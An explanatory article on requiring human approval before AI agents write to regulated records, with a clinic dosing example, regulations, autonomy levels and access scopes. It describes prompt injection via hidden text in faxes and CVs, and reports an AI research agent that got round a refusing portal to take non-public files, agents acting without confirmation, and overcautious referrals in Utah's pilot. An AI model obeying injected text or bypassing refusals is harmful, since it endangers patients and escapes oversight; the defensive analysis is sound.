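# Human approval before AI systems write to regulated records

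## Regulated records and what it means for an AI system to write to them

A record is regulated if a law or official rule governs its content, authorship, retention or correction. Hospitals, drug makers, banks and police forces keep such records, and many of them now use AI systems to draft entries. Most of those that do allow the AI only to propose an entry. A person must approve the entry before it counts, a log records the change, and a mark on the entry shows that AI wrote it.

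An organisation's system of record is the database or file it treats as authoritative. A write-back happens when an AI system creates or changes an entry there.

### Four kinds of record

The patient chart is the most familiar regulated record. US hospital rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) require the person responsible for providing or evaluating a service to date, time and authenticate the chart entry that describes it.

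A drug maker's batch record documents one production run. *Batch production and control records*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), lists what the record must contain, from the weights of the ingredients to specimens of the labels. The record must identify the people who performed and checked each significant step. If automated equipment performs the step, the record must still identify a person who checked it. That wording dates from 2008 at the latest, long before large language models.

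A bank prepares a suspicious-activity report when, for example, it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves illegal funds. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* gives the bank 30 days from detecting the facts to file the report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, or up to 60 days if it had no suspect at the start.

California has a statute specifically for police reports written with the help of AI. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires the officer who prepared the report to sign it, verifying that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.

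Unlike an office memo, a regulated record needs someone to answer for it, usually by name, and its author can't freely overwrite or discard it. The details vary between records. The bank report is the least strict about who must answer for it, since the regulation requires the bank to file but lets the bank decide whose judgement the text represents.

People also correct these records by adding to them. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, the electronic-records rule for companies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, states that "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." Medical charts work similarly. The health-privacy rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a provider who accepts a patient's request for an amendment to identify the affected records and append the amendment or link to it. The older text normally stays, so a later reader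 can see both the current chart and what a doctor saw at the time.

Retention periods vary by record. Hospitals keep charts for at least five years. A batch record must be kept for at least a year after the batch expires, under eCFR's *General requirements*, and a bank keeps its copy of a suspicious-activity report for five years from filing. California's statute requires a police agency to keep the AI's first draft of a report for as long as it keeps the finished report, but sets no number of years.

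These records matter because outsiders use them to establish what happened. Inspectors may photocopy a batch record on site. Hospitals hand over original charts under court orders and subpoenas. A bank must give investigators the documents behind a suspicious-activity report on request, but the report itself is confidential, and the bank must refuse a subpoena for it in private litigation. In a California Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association complained that officers' narratives in police reports too often "become the default truth, even when they contain errors or biases".

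### One entry, from draft to official record

Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant that reads charts and proposes updates to them. One patient takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and the medication list in the clinic's system of record shows a dose of 10 mg once a day. That entry is at version 3. After reading the patient's recent blood-pressure measurements, the assistant proposes 20 mg. The patient's physician is the approver, the person with authority to accept, edit or reject the proposal.

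Rules on charts also apply to small clinics. FindLaw's *Patient health records* gives a retention period of at least six years from the last entry for rural and federally qualified health centres. An older printing of the same rule in the Code of Federal Regulations lists physicians' orders and signatures among the chart's required contents.

The 20 mg proposal begins as a draft, which is content that stays outside the official record until someone approves it. FHIR, the standard format in which health-record systems exchange data, attaches a status to every medication order. *MedicationRequest Status Codes*, from HL7, which publishes the standard, defines a "draft" order as one that is not yet actionable, perhaps because it still requires sign-off, and an "active" order as one that is. A draft can therefore be stored in the same database as active orders, with only its status marking it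 as outside the official record. Another status, "entered in error", lets staff mark a mistaken order as invalid and leave it visible.

Once the physician accepts the new dose, the clinic's system saves it as version 4 and keeps version 3 in the history. HL7's interface documentation describes FHIR commands for retrieving a particular earlier version or the whole list of updates. A clinic could instead create a new order that links to the one it replaces, and HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest* provides a field for that link. The same format has a field for the requester, who is responsible for activating the order. That field can name either a practitioner or a device, so the clinic has to decide who is responsible for the dose.

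An entry of this kind involves five separate acts, and people who say an assistant "updated the chart" may mean almost any of them.

| Act | What happens | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Software retrieves existing data | The assistant retrieves the 10 mg entry and the blood-pressure measurements |
| Drafting | Software or a person prepares proposed content | The 20 mg proposal waits for review; the list still shows 10 mg |
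| Approving | An authorised person decides on the content | The physician accepts 20 mg |
| Posting | The system of record saves the content as official | Version 4 appears on the list, with 20 mg |
| Submitting | The organisation sends a record to a regulator | No such step for a dose change |

Approving and posting are the easiest to confuse. Approval is a person's decision, posting is an event in a database, and either can occur without the other. If the clinic's network drops just after the physician accepts the change, the list will still show 10 mg. In drug manufacturing, posting comes before approval of the whole record. Staff enter results as they work, and eCFR's *Production record review* requires the quality control unit to review and approve the complete record before the company may release the batch.

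A signature alone is not approval in the sense that matters here. For home health agencies, the eCFR defines authentication as a signature, or a secure computer entry, from a primary author "who has reviewed and approved the entry". California's police statute also distinguishes drafting from approving. It defines the "first draft" as the narrative that AI alone produced and the "official report" as the version the officer signed, and the draft does not count as the officer's statement.

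Submitting a record sends it to a recipient outside the organisation. A bank's analyst might accept an AI-drafted narrative and save it to the bank's own case file, and the bank might file the report with FinCEN two weeks later. Permission for an AI system to save the narrative does not imply permission to file the report.

### How an AI agent comes to write anything

A language model on its own produces text. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026) describes an AI agent, for readers in health IT, as a system that runs such a model in a loop to pursue a goal. The system plans, acts, observes what happened and adjusts until it finishes the task, hands it to a person or stops.

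An AI system acts through tools, which are ordinary software functions. A developer gives the model a list of tools, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, such as a call to fetch one patient's medication list, the program around the model runs the function and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. The program, not the model, accesses the database, often without human approval. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled". It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but does not require this.

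Test environments for clinical agents separate tools that read records from tools that write to them. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) lists nine tools that read a health record separately from three that simulate writing to one. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), the agent looks up laboratory results with GET, the standard web request for fetching data, and creates medication orders with POST, which sends data to be stored.

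A mistake by a tool that only returns text stays in the conversation until somebody acts on it, but a tool that writes to a record leaves its mistake where the next nurse or pharmacist will take it as settled. *Never the Number* (2026) makes a similar contrast: a right figure can later contradict a wrong one, but an executed action has already happened. The paper proposes that any component that can fabricate information may influence what the system proposes but never what it executes. It presents this rule as a hypothesis, and the researchers had not built a system that acts this way.

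*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) makes a finer division, sorting tools into four types. Pure tools only calculate, read tools look things up without changing anything, write tools make changes that someone can correct later, and destructive tools make changes that nobody can undo. The paper distinguishes write tools from destructive tools by the consequences of their changes. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message.

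The lisinopril entry is hard to classify under this scheme. In the database it is an ordinary write, and staff can restore 10 mg in seconds. But once the pharmacy has dispensed the stronger tablets and the patient has swallowed one, editing the list can't undo that. A clinic that classified its tools only by their effect on the database would misclassify the tool that writes this entry.

The model may not detect the difference either. Kovalenko and Redchych note that by default it receives a tool's name, description and inputs, but no statement of the tool's effect. The small open model they started from deleted items or sent messages without confirmation 94 times on one of their test sets, although its instructions included a rule to ask first. Larger models have a related problem with repeating writes. Creating an order twice can leave two orders, whereas reading a chart twice is harmless.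 Kovalenko and Redchych cite Li (2026), in which frontier agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where the outcome of the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice.

Tool makers can attach hints about a tool's effects. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog suggests that software might approve a tool automatically if a trusted source marks it read-only, and ask for confirmation before running a destructive one. The hints are advisory, so the program that receives them has to enforce any restrictions.

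That program also decides whether a given request is a draft or a post, and the agent may be unable to tell which. MedAgentBench, a well-known test environment, gives agents 300 clinical tasks, some of which call for recording an observation or ordering a medication. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) points out that the benchmark never forwards those writes to its record server. It only checks that the request is readable as data and then returns a success message. MedAgentBench's developers disclosed this shortcut, which they took because the server takes about 90 seconds to start. In a real clinic, too, an agent's report of a successful write is poor evidence that the record changed. A clinic can also use the same mechanism deliberately, sending the assistant's 20 mg request to a review queue and leaving the medication list unchanged.

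### Prompt injection

An agent's requests depend on the text it reads, and some of that text comes from strangers. Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system that reads it follow someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model follows the line as an instruction.

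This works because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text it is given. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, for years until programmers adopted methods that force the database to treat user input only as data. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equally complete fix, and advises designers to limit the harm with ordinary, rule-based software.

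The clinic's assistant might read referral letters, scanned faxes and messages from patients, and any of these could contain a sentence in white type telling it to set the lisinopril dose to 80 mg. Researchers have begun to measure this problem. *MPIB* (2026) provides 9,697 clinical test cases covering both direct injection and indirect injection, in which the instructions arrive in documents the system retrieves.

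The damage depends on what the assistant's tools can do. In the worst case, according to David C, the attacker can do anything that direct access to those tools would allow. If the assistant can only save drafts, the 80 mg appears in the physician's queue as a strange proposal, but if it can post, the dose goes onto the medication list.

### Four controls and their limits

Restricted access means giving the assistant only the permissions its task needs. For example, the clinic's assistant can read charts and save drafts but cannot alter the medication list or open the billing system. This limits what can go wrong, but it doesn't make the permitted work more accurate, so an assistant allowed to propose doses can still propose a wrong one.

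An approval gate is a technical check that refuses a write unless a valid approval for that exact write exists. It makes the physician's review a precondition rather than a custom. California's police statute doesn't go this far, since it requires a signature but doesn't require the software to reject an unsigned report. The gate cannot improve the physician's judgement, because someone who clicks "accept" without opening the chart passes the same check as someone who reads every line.

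The log, or audit trail, is the time-ordered history of who or what created, changed or deleted a record. Suppose the 80 mg dose reaches the medication list on a Monday night. A good log will let the clinic find out when that happened and through which account, but it will not stop the pharmacy from filling the order on Tuesday morning.

A label marks all or part of an entry as produced or influenced by AI. Readers who know how the text was produced may read it more carefully, but they can't tell from the label whether it is true. The clinic could correctly label the lisinopril entry as drafted by the assistant and approved by the physician even if 20 mg were the wrong dose for that patient.

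## Why automatic posting is usually blocked, and where it is allowed

Most organisations that let AI draft regulated records still block it from posting them, for reasons that predate AI. A person who signs a record vouches for its contents. Other people rely on the record, sometimes before anyone can correct it, and the organisation has to answer for a wrong entry no matter whose software wrote it. But no general law forbids automatic posting. Some laboratories already let software release results without human review, and Utah is running a pilot that is meant to end with an AI system renewing prescriptions on its own.

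### What a signature commits a person to

The Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records and signatures, 21 CFR Part 11, ties each electronic signature to one person. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. A company must verify people's identities before it issues them signatures. It must also certify to the agency that it intends those signatures to be as binding as handwritten ones.

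An AI agent logged in as a quality manager could fill in all the signature fields, and the record would then name the manager as the approver of a text they had never opened. Part 11 prohibits this by allowing only the owner of a password-based signature to use it, but it doesn't specify how closely the owner must read the text before signing.

Another rule for drug makers, 21 CFR 211.22(c), requires a firm's quality control unit to approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The unit can use any tools to draft a specification, but if software puts the draft straight into use, the unit has not made the decision the rule requires.

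Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. It also covers the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. It doesn't require a person to approve every output, except that two people must confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. In 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the start of Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

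People do sign things they haven't read, and a rule that asks only for a signature can't stop them. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a draft law on 24 November 2026 that would define review of clinical AI more tightly. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reached the patient, with authority to change or reject it. The draft lists practices that would not count:

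- spot-checking some outputs and passing the rest
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it
- verifying merely that the software worked or that someone filled in every field
- treating a clinician's silence as consent
- assigning the review to a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge the output.

The state wrote the draft for the 2027 legislative session and is still inviting comments on it. If that wording is kept, a clinic could not post the assistant's 20 mg dose as reviewed after an hour without a response from the physician.

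### Errors that spread, and who answers for them

A wrong dose on a medication list soon spreads. A pharmacist may dispense it, a hospital may copy it into its own chart on admission, and the clinic's AI assistant will rely on it the next time it proposes a change. By then, restoring the old version of the list corrects only one of the copies.

The timing of human review therefore matters as much as having one. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, treats drafting orders for approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency. It recommends human oversight before high-consequence or irreversible actions, because a nominal review at the end is less useful.

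Liability gives organisations another reason to require approval. Under Utah's draft, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, a clinician who acts on a wrong AI output would be presumed to have met the standard of care if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. That presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer. If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, anyone able in practice to configure or disable it could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. A clinic that switched its assistant from drafting to posting might well be one of them.

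Approvers take on some legal risk, including when they reject a proposal. In a Brown University experiment that Nonalgorithmic summarises, 652 adults read a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the story, 56.3% sided with the plaintiff. That rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, and fell to 48.8% when readers learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A physician who rejects the 20 mg dose leaves similar evidence, which could make accepting the dose feel safer.

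### The Purolea warning letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small firm in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled as relief for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA inspected it in October 2025. The resulting warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), is dated 2 April 2026 and has a separate passage on inappropriate use of AI.

The firm told investigators that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. A master record is the template for individual batch records, so an error in the master can carry over into every later batch.

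The FDA cited a violation of 211.22(c) because nobody had properly reviewed these documents for accuracy or for compliance with manufacturing rules. It did not point to a wrong figure in any AI-written document.

Investigators also found that the firm had distributed drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specifications. According to the FDA's letter, the firm replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

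Purolea had already stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

The case is weak evidence about how AI affects an otherwise competent manufacturer, because investigators saw insects and filth in the building, the firm released products without microbiological tests, and its quality unit had failed to review batch records before release. It is better evidence that approval depends on what the reviewer knows. A reviewer who did not already know the law could have read every document the agents produced and still not noticed that process validation was missing.

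### Europe's draft rule for drug manufacturing

European regulators proposed a stricter approach than the FDA took with Purolea. In July 2025 they published a draft of Annex 22, an AI supplement to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). According to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), the draft covers only models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI and large language models, and states that "such models should not be used in critical GMP applications".

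Critical applications are those that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A firm could still use a language model for other work if qualified staff were responsible for checking that the output suited its purpose. The six-page draft does not use the word "agent", but the exclusion would cover an agent built on a language model.

Many manufacturers and other stakeholders objected during the consultation. Paris (2026), reporting in *European GMP Regulations* from an industry conference in April 2026, describes a common complaint that the guidance should not ban a technology outright. Critics wanted the limits to depend on the intended use, how critical it was, and the controls and oversight around it.

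The regulators have good technical reasons for caution. Drapeau, who thinks the ban may not survive, finds that language models fit several of the draft's tests badly. A manufacturer is supposed to show that its test cases weren't used to train the model, which is impossible when the model was trained on a huge body of text the manufacturer has never seen. The draft also calls for confidence scores, so that a model can mark a case as undecided, but a language model can assign a high probability to a false sentence. And a supplier may change a hosted model whenever it chooses, so the manufacturer's test results may be for a version that no longer exists.

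Human review doesn't solve every problem. Under the draft, a firm that has tested a model less thoroughly may have to review every output and monitor the reviewer's performance as it would for any manual task. Drapeau infers that the less assurance a firm has about the model, the more it needs about the reviewer. He also notes that the requirement for a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces is awkward, because most firms have never measured the error rate of their human process.

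The European Medicines Agency began to reconsider the exclusion in 2026. It held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July to seek advice on guardrails and risk-based approaches, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. As of 11 August, according to Drapeau, the annex was not final and the published draft still contained the exclusion. The inspectors' working group planned to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026.

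### Approval in finance software

Some vendors also make human approval the default in their products. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released ten agent templates for banks and other financial firms. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* says that users review and approve the work "before it goes to a client, gets filed, or is acted on".

The job descriptions fit that statement. The month-end agent prepares journal entries and produces reports on closing the books. Another assembles files for the "know your customer" checks a bank uses to establish who its clients are, and it packages difficult cases for the compliance team.

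A person can approve an agent's work without watching each step. A firm can run the same templates on a nightly schedule or across a whole book of deals, with separate permissions for each tool and a log of every tool call. The agent may work for hours before anyone looks at the result. Anthropic's post is evidence of how the vendor intends people to use the product, but firms can adapt the templates to their own approval flows.

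### Where software posts without a person checking each entry

Laboratory computers routinely release blood-test results that no technologist has looked at, a practice called autoverification. Software compares each result with fixed rules and holds it for a person if, for example, the instrument reported an error, or the value is physically implausible or differs too much from the patient's last result. Laboratories would have to stop much of what they do if a signature always had to show that someone knew the content of an entry.

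*Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski et al., 2014) describes 13 years of automatic release at one laboratory, during which the share of results released automatically rose from 40% to 99.5%. The rules also caught rare faults, such as an albumin value higher than the total protein, which includes albumin. In this arrangement, people approve the rules rather than each result. Staff can feed the software invented results and see exactly which ones it holds back. A language model is much harder to test this way because it may answer the same question differently each time.

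Software that finalises normal chest X-ray reports goes further, because it uses a trained model to interpret an image. The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for such a product, ChestLink, in 2022. It reports only the X-rays in which it finds no abnormality and leaves the rest to radiologists. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach more generally, with AI acting alone for some patients and supporting clinicians for the others.

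*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested the ChestLink software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The software correctly withheld 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal images from automatic reporting, including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. For safety, its developers had set it to clear an image only when it had high confidence that the image was normal, so it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, or 7.8% of the whole set. The study used old images, so it couldn't show what happens when patients and their doctors receive the software's reports.

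#### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's pilot is closer to the clinic's situation, since a prescription renewal is an order in a patient's record and an AI agent handles the request. The state signed an agreement with the company Doctronic in January 2026. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company as long as the company followed a contract with safety and privacy protections.

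The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the system to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The system may not start a new prescription, handle controlled substances or change a treatment plan. For example, renewing lisinopril at 10 mg could qualify, but raising the dose to 20 mg would not.

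Doctors are supposed to reduce their oversight in stages. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) says Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of drugs before any prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a different plan, with checks on 10% of cases in the second phase and random sampling in the third. Neither checking afterwards nor sampling would count as meaningful review under Utah's draft law. The draft would allow such systems only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's.

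In August 2026, seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician had to approve every renewal. Its early results therefore measure how often physicians agreed with the system, not how safe it is alone. Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When they asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because no second physician reviewed the cases that the first had approved.

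The system also erred towards caution. Physicians judged 31% of its referrals unnecessary, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, and the state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

Later figures, which Nonalgorithmic takes from the public broadcaster KUER, are less encouraging. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. The company has reported no adverse events, but there have been too few renewals to establish much about safety. When n cases produce no harm, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For 600 renewals that is 1 in 200, even assuming no harm went undetected.

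Many of the objections concern which data the system can access. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in public materials showing that it could read laboratory results or physicians' notes, and warned that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A comment in *Drug Topics* (2026) uses the example of the clinic's own drug, lisinopril. A pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more of it, but the system can't.

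The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the benefits of access to a patient's chart against the information that American clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair, since a hurried doctor may not open the chart either. In later slides, the state nevertheless listed improved requirements for health records and the removal of one drug among its changes to the pilot.

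Medical bodies want doctors to keep checking prescriptions. The American College of Physicians objected to renewals "without contemporaneous physician review and accountability". In a letter of 20 April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board, which had learned of the agreement only after it was made, asked for the programme's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. When Utah authorised an AI system to issue first-time acne prescriptions that October, it again required doctors to review every case, as KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports.

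### Sorting writes by how much autonomy they can bear

These examples differ in who decides and when. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) offers a five-level scale for describing that difference.

| Level | Liu and Liu's name | What it could look like in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The assistant charts the patient's blood pressure |
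| A1 | Advisory decision support | It suggests that 10 mg may be too low |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the 20 mg order, which waits for the physician |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It posts certain entries within set limits, without asking each time |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the patient's blood pressure over months and adapts its plan |

A system moves from A1 to A2 when it prepares an action that is ready to execute, and from A2 to A3 when it can execute an action without someone authorising that case at the time. Anthropic's finance agents and the first phase of Utah's pilot are at A2. Autoverification and ChestLink are at A3.

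The level applies to a particular action in a particular workflow, not to the assistant as a whole. The same assistant might create reminders at A3 and change doses at A2. Liu and Liu illustrate the reasoning by applying the scale to documented systems and invented scenarios, but they don't show that two hospitals would assign the same level to the same action. They call for independent tests of whether hospitals would agree.

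Whether a write's level is acceptable also depends on factors that other frameworks cover. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* treats autonomy and impact separately, because two equally autonomous tools can have very different consequences. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, ask whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or compensate for it, and limit its consequences. They wrote those tests for AI that controls physical equipment, but a medication order also ends in a physical act. A clinic can combine these ideas with the signature rules into three questions about each type of write.

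1. **Does a rule require a named person to sign, order or approve the entry?** If so, keep it at A2 unless a regulator has granted an exception, as Utah did.
2. **Would someone notice a wrong entry and be able to undo it before it did harm?** If not, keep it at A2.
3. **How serious would the harm be, and how good is the evidence that the software avoids it?** The worse the harm, the more evidence the clinic needs before it moves the write to A3.

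Laboratory autoverification passes even though a wrong potassium result could do harm, because fixed rules and years of operation provide strong evidence and a doctor can repeat a surprising test. For X-rays, the procedure is stricter than current practice. It would keep ChestLink at A2 because nobody has much reason to look again at a scan the software has reported as normal.

The table applies the questions to five writes that could follow from the assistant's work on the lisinopril patient.

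| Write | Signature or order needed? | Chance to undo it | Harm if wrong | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder for a blood test after the dose change | No | Good, over several days | Low: a needless or badly timed test | A3 |
| Home blood-pressure reading, marked as unreviewed | No | Good until someone bases a dose on it | Moderate: it could distort the next dose | A3 with checks on identity and range, otherwise A2 |
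| Paragraph in the visit note explaining the change | Yes | Fair, but later readers may rely on it | Moderate | A2 |
| Change from 10 mg to 20 mg on the medication list | Yes | Poor once staff or a pharmacy act on it | Serious | A2 |
| Prescription for 20 mg sent to the pharmacy | Yes | Very poor after the pharmacy dispenses it | Serious | A2 |

The home reading is the hardest entry to classify because copying a number from a patient's monitor needs no medical judgement, yet the assistant bases its dose proposals on those readings. If it files another patient's reading of 170 under this patient's name, the physician may later approve 20 mg on evidence that looks sound. Fixed checks on the patient's identity and on implausible values make filing the reading more like filing a laboratory result and less like recording a language model's guess.

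The physician could approve the list change and the prescription on one screen, as long as it clearly shows both actions. A physician who agrees that 20 mg is the right dose may not want to send the prescription to the pharmacy today, since the patient may have a month's supply of 10 mg tablets at home and could take two.

An A3 permission also has to end when the evidence for it no longer applies. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget on the Utah pilot, warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after a customer has accepted it and nobody examines the new version as closely. Liu and Liu propose downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions that supported it no longer hold. If the vendor replaced the model behind the clinic's assistant, the clinic could return home readings to A2 until it had tested the new model.

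## Limiting what the AI system can reach

The clinic can count on its assistant to wait for the physician only if the assistant cannot post the 20 mg order itself. Security engineers call this kind of restriction least privilege. It also means that access ends once the task is finished.

Telling the assistant in its prompt not to post is a weak substitute for limiting its access. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the instruction files developers write for coding agents, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching technical control. Instructions can also be lost when a session grows too long and the software around the model replaces the older parts with a summary. In another study the paper cites, such summaries kept on average 17% of the user's constraints.

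An agent may also look for a way around a refusal. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an OpenAI research agent that was studying Australian spending on medicines in June 2026. When a government statistics portal kept refusing its requests, the agent found another way in without being told to. It retrieved non-public files and, according to the agency concerned, wrote records to an internal server.

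The clinic can restrict its assistant in six steps:

1. Give it an identity of its own.
2. List the records and fields that its task needs.
3. Grant permission to read, to draft and to change official entries separately.
4. Tie each permission to one patient and make it expire soon.
5. Keep the key for the final write in a separate component.
6. Check the values in every call, such as the patient and the dose.

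### An identity of its own

An assistant that logs in as the physician can do whatever the physician can do, and the record system can't distinguish the assistant's actions from the physician's. If the assistant has its own account, the clinic can give it fewer permissions than any clinician has, and can switch it off without locking anyone out.

Many hospitals haven't made this separation. *The Agentic AI Trust Gap*, published in September 2026 by the access-management software vendor Imprivata, surveyed 250 US healthcare leaders. Brinsa reports that 35% of their organisations run agents in clinical workflows under an identity delegated by a clinician. Another 46% mix delegated identities with service accounts, which belong to software rather than to a person, and only 16% use service accounts alone. A well-built system can delegate access without a shared password and record both the physician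 and the software acting for them.

Sometimes the IT department doesn't know that the agent exists. Pennic (2026), in *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*, reports a survey finding that 72% of organisations at least occasionally deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. That figure is a share of organisations, not of tools. In the same survey, 86% of leaders were confident they could fully control their agents, but only 17% thought existing identity systems would be sufficient without changes.

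Brinsa advises caution about these numbers, because the survey report ends with a product pitch and its methodology page gives neither the response rate nor the questionnaire. Other surveys have found similar problems. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 70% of 151 healthcare leaders had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without IT's knowledge. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, which isn't specific to healthcare, 52% of employees admitted using AI tools without approval, often through personal accounts. Okta also sells identity software. I would not rely on any single percentage here, but a clinic needs an inventory of its agents first, because it can't restrict one it hasn't found.

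### Reading, drafting and posting

To propose a new lisinopril dose, the assistant needs the patient's medication orders and blood-pressure readings. It also needs recent kidney and potassium results, which doctors check when they raise the dose. It doesn't need psychotherapy notes, billing data or anyone else's chart. Giving the assistant too little data is also dangerous, which was the critics' complaint about Utah's renewal system.

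Hospitals have long decided who may see which data. Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, argues that hospitals using AI agents must also consider what damage the software could do. For example, a read-only assistant might leak a patient's data, but it can't change their dose.

SMART on FHIR is a widely used standard for giving apps access to health records. An app requests scopes, short strings that name a type of record and the operations the app may perform on it. Version 2 scopes use the letters c, r, u, d and s for create, read, update, delete and search. Version 1 offered only "read" and "write", so an app that needed to create records could also get permission to delete them.

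A vendor in a hurry might request this scope:

```
user/*.cruds
```

The asterisk covers every type of record, and `user/` extends the grant to every patient whose chart the physician can open. A narrower request for the same task would be:

```
launch
patient/MedicationRequest.rs
patient/Observation.rs?category=vital-signs
patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory
```

The first line lets the physician open the assistant from a particular chart, and `patient/` limits it to that patient. The filters after the question marks allow blood pressure and laboratory results but exclude other data, such as questionnaire answers about alcohol. A real request would also identify the code list that defines each category. The assistant registers with the record server as its own app, so the server can record it separately from the physician who opened it.

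The narrow request doesn't let the assistant write to the chart. The assistant saves its proposal through a separate tool that can only add drafts to the clinic's review queue. Adding `patient/MedicationRequest.c` would normally let it create active orders as well as drafts. The standard's syntax allows a filter such as `?status=draft`, but servers differ in which filters they enforce, so the clinic would have to test whether its own server enforces this one.

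| What goes wrong | With the broad scope | With the narrow scopes and draft queue |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant confuses two patients with the same surname | It can change the other patient's dose | The server refuses to open the other chart |
| It misplaces a decimal and writes 200 mg | 200 mg reaches the medication list | 200 mg waits in the queue as a draft |
| Hidden text in a fax tells it to delete an allergy | The allergy can disappear from the chart | The server refuses |
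| Hidden text tells it to collect other patients' diagnoses | It can read them | It can read only this patient's medicines, vital signs and laboratory results |

### Expiry and the final write key

Permissions tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed. Brinsa describes an AI note-taker that joined a virtual meeting about liver patients at an Ontario hospital in September 2024. It joined through the calendar of a physician who had left 15 months earlier but was still on the recurring invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the result to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

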